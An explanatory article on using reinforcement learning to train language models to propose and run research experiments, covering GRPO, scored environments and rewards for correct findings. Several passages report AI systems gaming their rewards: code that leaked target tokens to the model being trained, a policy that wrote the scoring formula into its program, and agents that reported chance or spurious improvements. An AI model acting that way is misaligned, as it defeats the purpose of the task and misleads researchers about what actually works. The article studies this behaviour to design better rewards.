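# Training research skill with reinforcement learning on experimental tasks

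## Background: rewards, experiments and research judgement

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving its attempts at a task numerical scores and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Much of the early success with language models came in mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check an answer. More recently, research groups have applied the method to research itself. A model proposes an experiment, software runs it, and the measured result becomes the score.

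The companies that build the most capable models have a direct interest in training models to do research. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher, and Help Net Security reported a target date of March 2028 in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also announced that it already had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In such tasks, someone else has already chosen the problem. Whether training can also teach a model to choose problems well depends partly on which parts of research a program can score.

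### The stages of research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four kinds of work: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. A slightly finer division is more useful for thinking about rewards. A researcher chooses a question, proposes an idea, implements it (in AI research, usually as code), runs the experiment, interprets the result and decides what to do next.

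Programs are best at scoring the middle steps of this sequence. They can detect whether code runs and read the number a finished experiment produces, such as a newly trained model's accuracy on a test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, found that checks were strongest at coding and execution and weakest at the two ends, where someone must decide what is worth studying and whether a result is real. A new idea has no answer key when it is proposed, so a person or another model usually rates its novelty instead. Only nine of the 24 working systems in the survey reported any method for checking novelty.

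Even in the middle, a score measures less than it may seem to. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) points out that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. A completed run therefore does not prove that anyone tested the idea. A program can grade an interpretation only by comparing it with something independent, such as a repeat of the experiment. It can grade the choice of what to do next by the result of the next experiment, but an experiment that clears up a confusion may not improve any metric.

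A research problem is outcome-gradable if a program can score success on it. One example is making a small model more accurate within a fixed training time, but deciding whether that is a good use of a research team's year is not outcome-gradable.

### One task, step by step

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built two environments for training a model to propose research ideas. An environment consists of a task, its tools and data, and the procedure that scores what the AI system does. In one environment, the task was to find a better way to train a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems. The environment supplied working code for a standard training method, a fixed set of problems and a time limit. The measure of success was the highest accuracy the small model reached on a separate set of validation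 problems. With the supplied code, the small model reached 48.0%.

A second, larger model, Qwen3-30B, proposed the improvements. This was the model being trained, which is called the policy when viewed as a rule for choosing actions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a policy as a function that takes the history of an interaction and assigns a probability to each possible next action. A language model's actions are mostly tokens, the short pieces of text it writes one after another.

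A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. Here the policy read the supplied code, wrote out its reasoning and described an idea in ordinary language. A code-writing model turned the idea into changes to the supplied code, with up to two rounds of revision if the changes did not fit. A scheduler found a free graphics processor, where the altered code trained the small model. The reward was the trained model's accuracy, or 0 if the code failed. This is an execution reward, meaning that it comes from running the proposed experiment and measuring the result.

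Such a reward depends on both the idea and its implementation, so a promising idea can earn 0 if the model writing the code fails to implement it. In a test before any training, Si and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Sonnet implement its own ideas for the mathematics task, and 84% ran. When OpenAI's GPT-5 implemented ideas from Claude, 42% ran.

In the last step, the training algorithm compares a group of rollouts and updates the policy's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour. Si and colleagues used groups of 256 ideas, each run on its own processor. After each update, the policy proposed a new group. The code-writing model and the scoring procedure stayed fixed throughout.

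In this set-up the rollout ends before the result arrives, so it doesn't include interpreting the result. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, add the decision about what to do next. Their policy sees earlier proposals and their outcomes before it makes a new proposal, which should lower a model's prediction error as far as possible below that of a reference recipe. Because experiments are expensive, they trained the policy mostly on predictions of this gain.

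### From scores to an update

Si and colleagues used an algorithm called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The standard method before it needed a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the average score of the group instead. The advantage of a rollout is its distance from that average:

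advantage = reward − group mean

The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy makes four proposals for the mathematics task. The code for one fails and scores 0, one only matches the supplied method's 0.48, and the other two reach 0.50 and 0.62. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is about 0.237.

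| Reward | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | −1.69 |
| 0.48 | +0.08 | +0.34 |
| 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.42 |
| 0.62 | +0.22 | +0.93 |

The algorithm then makes the model more likely to write the three proposals with positive advantages and less likely to write the failed one, while limiting how much a single update can change the model.

The proposal that scored 0.48 did not improve on the 48.0% baseline, but training still reinforces it because the failed run lowered the group's mean. If the first proposal had scored 0.48 instead of failing, the mean would have been 0.52, and the proposals at 0.48 and 0.50 would all have had negative advantages. GRPO compares a proposal with the policy's other current attempts, not with the baseline. While many attempts fail, an unambitious idea that reliably runs gets a positive advantage. If all four proposals score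 the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation also matters. In the altered group (0.48, 0.48, 0.50 and 0.62), the standard deviation is only about 0.058. The best proposal scores just 0.10 above the mean, but the division raises its advantage to 1.71, nearly twice what the same proposal received in the table. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that this distorts training across questions. When answers are either right or wrong, rewards vary little on very easy and very hard questions, so the division gives those questions extra weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) quantifies the effect. If the policy solves a question with probability p, the division changes the weight on a small improvement from 1 to 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 for a question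 it solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves once in a hundred attempts.

Lin and colleagues also do not divide by the standard deviation. They scale the rewards for each task beforehand, partly by how much the reference result varies between repeated runs. Omitting the division seems sensible for experiments, where a gap of a point or two may be chance, because dividing by a very small standard deviation enlarges chance differences as much as real ones.

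In the simplest form of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a sentence with a good idea gets no more credit than the padding around it. A process reward is meant to assign credit more precisely by scoring intermediate steps as well as the final result. These steps were lines of mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath*, and in research they might include a valid check on a surprising result.

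### Training, prompting and search

A developer can get better experiments from a model without training it, by prompting it with instructions and perhaps a record of past experiments. The record may improve the model's proposals, but its weights don't change, so any improvement from the record is lost when the record is removed. When Si and colleagues sampled 50 ideas for the mathematics task from a prompted Claude-4.5-Sonnet, the best reached 60.4%.

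Evolutionary search adds selection. Si and colleagues ran a batch of 50 ideas, then wrote the results into the prompts for the next batch. In some prompts, they included ideas that had beaten the baseline and requested variants that combined their strengths. In others, they included a random sample of earlier ideas and requested something different. The search began with equal numbers of each kind and shifted towards variants as it went on. With Claude-4.5-Sonnet, it found a method that reached 69.4%. Such a search produces a good training method and a file of tested ideas, but it leaves the model unchanged.

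Training changes the weights, so the model's proposals change even when its prompt contains no experimental records. What it has learned may carry over to new tasks, including any bad habits from a flawed reward. Lin and colleagues compared prompting with training: they gave OpenAI's GPT-6-sol 300 experimental records in its prompt and trained the smaller Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning. Several well-known studies of AI research agents test only prompted models, so they provide evidence of what those models can already do, but only indirect evidence of what training would teach.

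### Research judgement

Research judgement, or research taste, is the ability to choose questions, ideas and next experiments that turn out to be worth pursuing. *rTaste* (2026) includes in its definition that the researcher has to choose before knowing the outcome, which is what makes this hard.

Papers define research judgement differently. Lin and colleagues define it as "deciding what to try", and in their experiments the problem is already given. *TasteVal* (2026) also uses a fixed problem, and covers the design of experiments and the conclusions a model draws from them. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, use the term more broadly, for judgement about what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Two benchmarks of "taste" may therefore have little in common.

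For training, the most important distinction is between small tactical choices and the choice of a project. Tactical choices include whether to repeat a surprising run and which of two experiments would better separate two explanations. The researcher often learns within hours or days whether such a choice was good. The choice of a project may take months or years to prove right or wrong, and by then luck and execution have also affected the outcome. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes project choice as coming before any reliable short-term objective is available. GRPO learns by comparing many scored attempts at the same task, and it isn't feasible to run 256 versions of a two-year project for that comparison.

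### Reward hacking, and why the reward matters for alignment

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, in the other environment that Si and colleagues built, the experiment was to train a small language model to predict the next token of a text, and a lower prediction error earned a higher reward. Several times during development, AI-generated changes to the small model's attention mechanism, which combines information from different places in a text, gave the model access to the tokens it was meant to predict. It could then score well without having learned to predict anything. The researchers responded with a test procedure that makes the small model predict one token at a time. AI agents have found other ways to cheat, and a designer has to anticipate them.

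Training AI systems to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, requires deciding what to reward. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton wrote that automating safety research will require teaching models to do well at tasks that are hard to verify, such as coming up with research ideas and evaluating them. Chan and colleagues warn that automation may speed up progress in safety less than progress in capabilities, because safety progress is harder to measure. An AI system that hides its misbehaviour may look safer than it is. Rewarding low measured misbehaviour could also favour methods that merely teach a model to hide its misbehaviour.

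Researchers differ over what to reward. Some think measured results are enough, because a model that must improve them on many different tasks will learn whatever judgement that requires. Critics answer that a better result can come from luck, a mistake or cheating, and that training should reward correct findings. Others would have models learn judgement from records of past research. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), for example, describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to predict which of two ideas performs better. Sceptics think that research judgement can't be scored at all, because the most important choices come before anyone has a reliable measure of success.

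## The case for rewarding measured results

The most direct way to reward research skill is to reward the measured result. If a change to a training method raises a small model's accuracy from 48% to 60%, a program can record the gain, and nobody has to judge whether the idea was good. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) calls automated research a "natural fit" for reinforcement learning, because an agent already produces complete attempts and running them supplies the rewards.

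Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) make the argument most plainly in the conference abstract of *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. In their account, machine learning engineering (building and tuning models for a particular dataset) has a clear objective: use the available computing power to get the best result on a task, as measured by a program. They argue that when such a program exists, updating a model's weights can make better use of computing power and experience than storing past attempts for use in prompts.

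Rewarding measured results also offers some protection against persuasive writing. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, point out that a fluent model can make any idea sound bold, but the idea may still fail when someone runs it. Training a model to imitate researchers teaches it to propose what they would have proposed. Rewarding it for results doesn't limit it to what they already know, because it can earn reward with a method they would have rejected.

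It is harder to show that skill at raising a score is research skill. On a single task, the model may raise the score with a trick that works only there. Lu and colleagues draw the same distinction and describe research as the ability to make discoveries on one problem after another. Training therefore needs many different tasks, each with a limited budget. To do well on all of them, a model would have to guess which changes will help and work out why some runs failed, with little budget for bad ideas. If it learns to do that, nobody needs to define research judgement or score it separately.

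### The parts of a scored environment

The argument depends on the quality of the environments. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) define a task as T = (q, d, C, V), where q is the problem description, d a dataset, C the starting code and V a procedure that turns any submission into a single number. The agent can edit files, run code and submit solutions for a limited number of rounds, and is scored on its best submission. Careful designers also limit computing time, keep the scorer out of the agent's reach and reserve a test that the agent never sees.

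A suitable problem has outcomes that can be graded but leaves room for new ideas. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the automated executor that Si and colleagues used, gives this as the reason for choosing open-ended problems with well-established baselines. The problem description must also rule out changes that would raise the score without answering the research question. One of Lu and colleagues' environments tests whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can train without the normalization steps that keep its internal signals at a steady scale. The agent must raise accuracy on an image-classification test without changing the model's size, data or pretraining, because a bigger model, for example, might score higher without showing whether the normalization steps are needed.

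The baseline code is a working solution with room for improvement. It gives the agent a starting point and provides a reference for scoring. The data stay fixed so that differences in score reflect differences in method. A compute budget is necessary for the same reason, since an agent could otherwise get a better result by training for longer. Lu and colleagues enforce the budget with software outside the agent rather than with instructions. The software rejects any job the agent requests that would exceed the remaining budget.

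One environment in *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) shows how the scorer and the held-out test work. The agent estimates the state of a simulated weather system from noisy observations of half its variables. It can test its method freely on 160 development cases. The final score comes from 324 other cases with different simulation conditions, and the agent does not see this score while it works. Before the agent's code runs, the scorer loads the test data into memory and deletes the copy on disk. A separate model reads the submitted code and gives it zero if it breaks the rules of the task. These protections were incomplete, and some environments left other grading materials accessible.

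To compare tasks with different units, Wang and colleagues put results on a common scale:

score = (result − starting result) ÷ (target − starting result)

In the weather task, the baseline's average error is 1.786 and the target, which may be unattainable, is 1.156. A method from a published paper reaches 1.390, so its score is (1.390 − 1.786) ÷ (1.156 − 1.786), or about 0.63. An agent that scores higher has done better than the published method under the same conditions.

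### MLGym

In February 2025, Nathani, Madaan and colleagues (2025) published *MLGym*, an early attempt to provide such environments for training, with 13 tasks in areas including computer vision, language modelling and game theory. In reinforcement learning, a "gym" is a standard software interface through which a training program sends actions and receives observations and rewards. They presented theirs as the first for AI research agents, but did not report training a model on it. They tested five prompted models, including GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet. The models usually improved on the baselines by finding better hyperparameters (settings of a training run, such as its learning rate), but produced no new algorithms or hypotheses.

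Nathani and colleagues also proposed a scale of research ability from Level 0, reproducing a paper, to Level 5, pursuing a research agenda for months or years. Their tasks are at Level 1, improving a baseline that is not the best known method. Level 4 is the first that includes identifying important research questions. Most environments that later groups used for training still supply the research question.

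### Slow experiments and partial credit

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on measured results. The tasks came from MLE-bench, a benchmark based on competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. The model wrote a plan and a program, software ran the program, and the reward was the program's score on the competition's test data.

One difficulty was that some programs take much longer to run than others. To avoid leaving processors idle, many training systems update the policy as results arrive, so fast programs produce more updates. If the policy chooses program x with probability π(x), and x takes time Δt to run, then in a training period of length T:

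number of results ≈ π(x) × T ÷ Δt

A program that takes 1 second contributes a hundred times as many results as an equally likely program that takes 100 seconds. On a text-classification task, the policy settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical model that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored higher.

Yang and colleagues multiply each update by the program's running time, which cancels the division by Δt. They also divide by the batch's average running time to prevent very large updates. With this correction, the policy tried slower but better methods, such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Its programs still tended to become faster during training.

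The other difficulty was that a program that crashed while saving its answers got no more credit than one that couldn't load the data. Yang and colleagues addressed this with a simple process reward. A second copy of the model, which they did not train, inserts print statements such as "loaded data" into each program. A complete failure earns −10, and each expected message adds 0.1, so a program that prints two of them before crashing earns −9.8. A program that finishes with a valid answer earns its actual score, usually between −1 and 1. The untrained copy has to insert the messages because the model being trained could otherwise learn to print them without doing the work.

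The researchers then compared the best of 128 programs from the trained model with the best solutions that larger prompted models found in 24 hours or more. The larger models worked inside AIDE, a scaffold, meaning software that organises an agent's attempts. The small trained model had the best result on eight of 12 tasks, and on average it did 22% better than Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Four of the tasks show how much the outcome varied:

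| Task | Better score | Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | Claude-3.5-Sonnet, prompted | Qwen2.5-3B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf classification | Lower | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.124 |
| Author identification | Lower | 0.596 | 0.701 | 0.404 |
| Essay scoring | Higher | 0.331 | 0.794 | 0.746 |
| Patent phrase matching | Higher | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.527 |

Training helped the small model even on tasks where it did not catch up. But the comparison favours training in several ways. Yang and colleagues chose tasks on which the untrained model could already produce at least one valid solution in 128 tries. They trained a separate model for each task, for one to three days on eight graphics processors. The same grader supplied the rewards and the final scores, so there was no held-out test. The results are good evidence that training can find a strong solution to a known problem. They provide no evidence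 about new problems, which Yang and colleagues leave to future work.

Correcting the bias towards fast programs doesn't teach a policy when a slow program is worth the wait. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, charge each program for its running time:

relative reward = score − (reward rate × running time)

The reward rate is an estimate, from past attempts, of how much reward a good choice of programs earns per second. If the rate is 0.01, a program that scores 0.80 in 10 seconds has a relative reward of 0.70. One that scores 0.85 in 30 seconds has only 0.55, because the extra 20 seconds subtract more than the extra accuracy adds.

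This rule creates a new loophole, because a program that crashes on its first line uses almost no time and so receives almost no penalty. Tian and Yang close it by treating every failure as if it had used the full time limit and adding a penalty of −10. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite, an easier part of the benchmark. With the same time budget, their method did 19.2% better on average than ordinary reinforcement learning, leaving out the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. Research judgement includes deciding whether an experiment is worth the time it takes, and the policy learned something about this from scores and running times alone.

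### Single steps and whole attempts

Yang and colleagues had the policy write a whole program at once. Research usually takes many steps, and a full attempt can take hours. In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) avoided running full attempts during training. They collected 10,000 attempts by a prompted GPT-4o-mini agent on nine tasks and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. During reinforcement learning, they placed the policy at points within these recorded attempts and had it choose only the next action.

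An invalid action or a programming error earned −1, and a valid action that did not edit the code earned 0. A successful edit earned the improvement it made, divided by the gap between the baseline and the best human score. If the baseline accuracy is 50% and the best human result is 90%, an edit that raises accuracy from 60% to 70% earns 0.25. The weakness of this reward is that gathering information earns nothing, even if it makes a later improvement possible.

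On ten tasks outside the training set, the trained model improved on the starting code by 15.9% on average, compared with 2.9% when the researchers trained it on whole attempts. The improvement also grew with the variety of training tasks, from about 3% with three tasks to 6% with six and 16% with nine. This is what supporters of measured rewards would expect. But two of the ten tasks account for nearly four-fifths of the average, and on six the improvement was below 2%.

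Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead made whole attempts fast enough to train on. They had language models turn 60 Kaggle tasks into 848 artificial ones with 50 to 200 data samples each, compared with an average of about 4 million in the originals. This cut the average running time of a program from 196 seconds to 14, so GRPO could compare complete attempts of up to 20 steps. The reward was up to 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.3 for a valid submission, and up to 0.6 more depending on how many performance thresholds the submission passed.

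Zhou and colleagues tested the trained models on real Kaggle tasks of normal size. Qwen3-30B would have won medals on six of 22 tasks, up from three before training. Qwen3-8B went from three to five and Qwen3-14B from four to five. On a larger set of 62 tasks, Qwen3-30B's score relative to human competitors rose from 29.1 to 38.6 with one scaffold (the software around the model), but only from 26.0 to 28.7 with another. Practice on tiny artificial problems seems to help with real ones, though how much it helps depends on the scaffold.

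### Producing environments in bulk

If variety matters, researchers need far more environments than they can write by hand. Cai and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate them. It proposed 1,000 topics, and software searched a public collection for a dataset to suit each one. For the 914 topics that passed this stage, GPT-5 wrote starting code and a scorer, then attempted the task. If the attempt produced an error, GPT-5 either repaired the code using the error message or rewrote it from scratch. Mixing the two worked better than always repairing, which tended to preserve a flawed design, or always starting again, which threw away useful work. The process yielded 555 working environments.

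"Working" means only that the environment runs and returns a finite score. GPT-5 made up to 256 attempts at each task and never beat the baseline on 195 of the 555. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the collection includes hard tasks, but GPT-5 may also have failed on some tasks because they were poorly designed.

Cai and colleagues used the scores to select successful attempts by GPT-5 for smaller models to imitate, rather than as rewards for reinforcement learning. Training on these attempts raised the average score on MLGym by 5.7% for a model with 4 billion parameters, 9.1% for one with 8 billion and 5.9% for one with 14 billion. On another benchmark, MLAgentBench, the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.13 to 0.42 on a normalised scale. Before training, the models often failed by repeating edits that did not work, and afterwards they were better at trying something else.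 The researchers acknowledge that imitation teaches a model to carry out and refine experiments but does not directly reward exploration or novelty, and they name reinforcement learning as the next step.

Published papers are another useful source of tasks because researchers once considered their problems worth solving. Wang and colleagues built 210 environments from papers in 18 fields. One AI agent writes the task, another reproduces the paper's method without seeing the first agent's implementation, and a third reviews the result. In the main run of 180 environments, 79% needed at least one repair. Human experts who reviewed 90 of these rated them highly on room for improvement and on how well the scorer told good solutions from bad. They rated them lower on resistance to shortcuts and faithfulness to the original paper.

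Wang and colleagues report no training on these environments. They tested four prompted models, and each made three attempts in a row with access to its earlier code and notes. On 68 of 120 environments, at least one model did better than the reproduced method from the paper.

Lu and colleagues released the largest of these collections, Scientist World, which has 1,000 environments from papers on AI. AI agents build the environments in four roles. A reproducer implements the paper's method and repeats its main experiment. A designer writes the problem, rules and scorer, a packager makes the result run on other machines, and a verifier checks it. Different models take turns, and each checks the previous one's reported results. These checks sent 37% of the environments back to an earlier stage at least once.

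The builders may shrink an experiment to save computing time. In 99% of the finished environments, the reproduced scores fell within a small margin of those in the paper. Matching the paper's scores is a stronger check than confirming that the code runs, because it compares the scorer's output with a result that someone obtained independently.

Lu and colleagues test two abilities separately. In "improve" mode, an agent receives the paper's method and tries to beat it, while in "innovate" mode it receives only the problem and must design its own method. On ten of the environments that are cheaper to run, prompted frontier models beat the paper's reproduced method in 84% of "improve" attempts and 74% of "innovate" attempts. A model's rank in one mode was only loosely related to its rank in the other, so an environment that always supplies a method may leave part of research skill untrained.

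The same tests give some evidence that a high score reflects good research. Computing time and the number of steps an agent took explained almost none of the variation in scores. A language model rated the quality of the research without seeing the scores, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with them. This supports the case for measured rewards, but less strongly than the correlation suggests. The ratings included whether a new idea worked and how far it changed the metric, so some of the agreement comes from how research quality was defined.

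Lu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to propose ideas. They first trained it on 1,000 examples of reasoning and ideas from recorded attempts. They then applied GRPO to 1,500 ideas whose results they had already measured, so this stage required no new experiments. To test the model, they had GPT-5.6 Sol implement its ideas on ten papers held out of training. On their scale, 0 matches the paper's method, and 100 is the average distance from it, in either direction, among a reference group of frontier models.

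The median score was 41 before training, 84 after imitation and 106 after reinforcement learning. Since the same model implemented every idea, the improvement came from the proposals. But imitation accounts for about two-thirds of it, and ten papers are a small sample. The experiment is evidence that training on measured results can improve proposals for new problems, at least when a much stronger model carries them out.

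### What the view assumes

All of this assumes that a higher score reflects progress toward the goal. One task that Yang and colleagues used was to train a model to pick out the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment. Instead of training a model, the policy wrote the scoring formula into its program and used it to search the test tweets for a phrase. Wang and colleagues found that 37% of the repairs to their environments involved a way to gain score without doing the intended work. Scores can also mislead because of chance, and the weaker models in their tests more often accepted improvements smaller than the standard error, a measure of how much a result varies by chance.

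Ding and colleagues add that a trustworthy reward must reflect what the agent ran, not just a logged summary of it. Outsiders can rarely check this, because developers who release a research agent usually don't publish a version of the reward that others can run.

The view also assumes that the skill transfers to problems outside the training set. The results from ML-Agent and Scientist World are encouraging, but their test tasks, like their training tasks, have measurable outcomes. When Lu and colleagues selected papers, they kept those that mainly improve a measurable quantity and excluded those that mainly contribute a theory, a dataset, a benchmark or a single finding. Wang and colleagues likewise required a numerical objective and a metric that a script can compute. Success on a new paper from such a collection is evidence of transfer to other problems whose outcomes can be graded. Anthropic's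 automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose and run alignment experiments by themselves, would also need to work on problems that nobody has yet found a good way to score.

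## The case for rewarding correct findings

The goal of science is to reach true conclusions, but an agent that earns reward only by raising a metric has no reason to report that an effect is absent or that its own best result came from a bug. Some researchers would therefore reward agents for reaching correct conclusions.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that AI agents worsen an old problem in science. Agents can quickly produce many plausible analyses, which makes it easy to select the ones that support a publishable claim, while nobody runs the experiments that might refute it. Fa and Culjak want agents to spend their effort looking for ways a claim could fail. Rewarding agents for a high score gives them little reason to do this.

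### A dataset with no signal

Suppose an agent receives 40 blood measurements for each of several hundred patients and has to find out whether they predict who recovers. The designer invented the data and decided each patient's recovery by tossing a coin, so the right answer is that the measurements predict nothing. (BaitBench, a benchmark for cheating by research agents, also includes a task with no signal.)

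The agent can test its prediction methods on 100 validation patients. Any method will get 50 right, give or take 5. A single method has a 3% chance of getting 60 or more right, but if the agent tries 20 methods with independent predictions, there is about a 44% chance that at least one will. The best of the 20 will get about 59 patients right on average.

| What the agent does | Average accuracy on validation patients | Average accuracy on new patients | Correctness reward |
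|---|---|---|---|
| Tests one method and reports no relationship | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Tests 20 methods and reports the best as a discovery | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0 |

Rewarding validation accuracy gives an agent that reports a false discovery a higher reward than one that correctly reports no relationship. Scoring on a held-out test set removes that advantage, but both agents then receive 0.50, so only a reward for correctness favours the true report. The designer must also include datasets with real effects, or the policy will learn to answer "no relationship" without examining the data.

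*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompted agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, on data without a signal. The researchers took 11 real datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and shuffled every column independently to destroy any relationship between them. They compared 100 answers on the real data with 100 on the shuffled data. On five datasets, the agent leaned towards yes and clearly distinguished the real data from noise. On the other six, a yes was not well supported, although a single run could still produce one. The agent's average answer was no on five of those six, so it was usually right to be doubtful. But it read too much into weak estimates and favoured whichever statistical test gave the most positive result. Its stated confidence also poorly predicted how stable its conclusions were.

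### Simulated worlds with hidden mechanisms

The designer can reward a correct finding only if they know what it is. One way to ensure this is to build a simulated world and hide how it works from the agent.

*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is an early environment of this kind, with 120 tasks in eight topics. In one task, the agent measures crystals with several instruments to find out what determines their resonance frequency, then uses the answer to start a reactor. In one version, the hidden rule is that the frequency equals 96 times the density reading plus 102. The environment separately scores whether the agent completed the task, whether it took relevant steps, and whether it stated the rule in its notes.

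Scoring task completion and knowledge separately matters because it is possible to complete a task without understanding it. Eleven human scientists completed 66% of the tasks they tried, on average, but scored only 55% for the knowledge they found. When stuck, they sometimes resorted to brute force, such as trying every possible frequency to start a reactor. A reward for starting the reactor would give full credit for that approach.

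*Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes SciGym, a benchmark that uses published mathematical models of real biochemical systems. Software removes all the reactions from a model, and the agent tries to recover them by varying the starting amounts of substances and observing how the concentrations change. A program then compares the proposed reactions with the true ones. To prevent agents from recognising a known system, Duan and colleagues replaced the names of its parts with random four-character codes.

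Researchers tested six prompted models on 137 small systems of reactions. The best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, had an F1 score of 0.34 for identifying which substances each reaction uses and produces. F1 penalises both missing and invented reactions. Its score fell to 0.18 when it also had to identify substances that only change a reaction's speed. The models' proposed mechanisms became less accurate when the researchers changed the starting amounts, which suggests that the models had partly fitted their explanations to their own experiments.

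*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores prediction and explanation separately. In its environment, an agent studies one crystal and predicts the frequency of another that obeys the same hidden equations. With six linked variables, a prompted GPT-5.2 that saw only past measurements predicted correctly 92% of the time, but its F1 score for recovering the causal links was 0.47. When it could also run experiments, it predicted correctly 80% of the time and its F1 score was 0.80. A reward for prediction would therefore favour using past measurements alone, even though the model explained the system better when it could experiment.

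A simulated world can still have loopholes, so *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) tests each level of difficulty with scripted programs before accepting it. On 64 trial versions, a program that reasons almost perfectly from the evidence must succeed at least 75% of the time, the best program that doesn't reason from the evidence at most 25%, and each known shortcut at most 35%. Frontier models now solve most of the harder tasks that pass this test. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was prompted but not trained on these tasks, solved 71 of 84, compared with 79 for the near-perfect program. The model had the most trouble with investigations of eight or more linked stages, solving 8 of 14.

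Lorup also trained a model with 9 billion parameters on simulated replication studies, separate from the main collection. In each study, the agent receives a claim about a treatment, the original laboratory's data, a log of quality problems and a budget for a new experiment. It analyses the data, runs a replication and decides whether to retain, revise or reject the claim, or to report that the evidence is insufficient. The reward is 1 if a program accepts the whole attempt and 0 otherwise. After training on 384 of these studies, the model's success rate on 30 new ones rose from 22% to 72%. This was a single training run, but it shows that a model can learn when earning the reward sometimes requires rejecting a claim or withholding judgement.

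A correct answer can still come from a bad method. In another experiment, Lorup trained the same model mainly on successful attempts, most of them its own. Some tasks asked for the joint effect of several causes, which the model should have measured by experiment. It relied on existing observations instead in 5 of 23 attempts before training and 19 of 24 afterwards. Estimates made this way are close enough to count as correct only 7% to 16% of the time, but the model rarely succeeded any other way, so training may have reinforced lucky guesses. Lorup recommends keeping only the attempts that include the necessary experiment.

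### SciDisco: real data and rewards for each step

The other way to know the answer is to use real data that someone has already analysed. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with SciDisco, a system with 1,686 tasks, mostly in economics, medicine, biology and earth science. SciDisco also rewards the steps that lead to the answer.

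To make a task, software takes a public dataset and selects statistical question templates that suit the data. A language model fills in the templates with variables from the dataset. The software then runs a reference analysis and keeps the question only if the analysis works and produces findings that a program can check. The agent receives the question, the data and a sandbox (an isolated workspace for running code). It doesn't see the reference answer or the scoring program.

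The scoring program uses a hidden graph of evidence. Each node in the graph is a step in the analysis. It specifies which operations count as performing the step, what evidence they must produce and which steps must come first. One task asks whether the number of flu-like illnesses in one age group helps to predict the total a week later. Its graph has ten steps of analysis and a submission:

| Step | Prerequisite |
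|---|---|
| 1. Load the data | None |
| 2. Sort and summarise the series | Step 1 |
| 3. Match each week with the week before | Step 2 |
| 4. Fit a statistical model | Step 3 |
| 5–10. Run six checks, including one for patterns in the model's errors and one for whether other methods agree | Step 4 |
| 11. Submit the conclusion | Steps 2–10 |

The agent can run the six checks in any order once it has fitted the model. It earns nothing for repeating a step, combining several steps in one turn or submitting early. The program derives the important quantities from the code's execution, so the agent can't earn credit by printing a plausible number.

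If a task has N steps before submission, the reward for each turn is:

turn reward = 1 ÷ (N + 1) if the turn completes a new step, and 0 otherwise

In the flu task, N is 10, so each completed step earns 1/11, or about 0.091. The training algorithm, DiscoPO, is a variant of GRPO that compares eight rollouts turn by turn. Suppose six rollouts complete a step on their fourth turn and two repeat earlier work. The average reward for that turn is 0.068, so the six successful turns get an advantage of +0.023 and the other two get −0.068. A rollout can therefore get credit for a good step even if it fails later.

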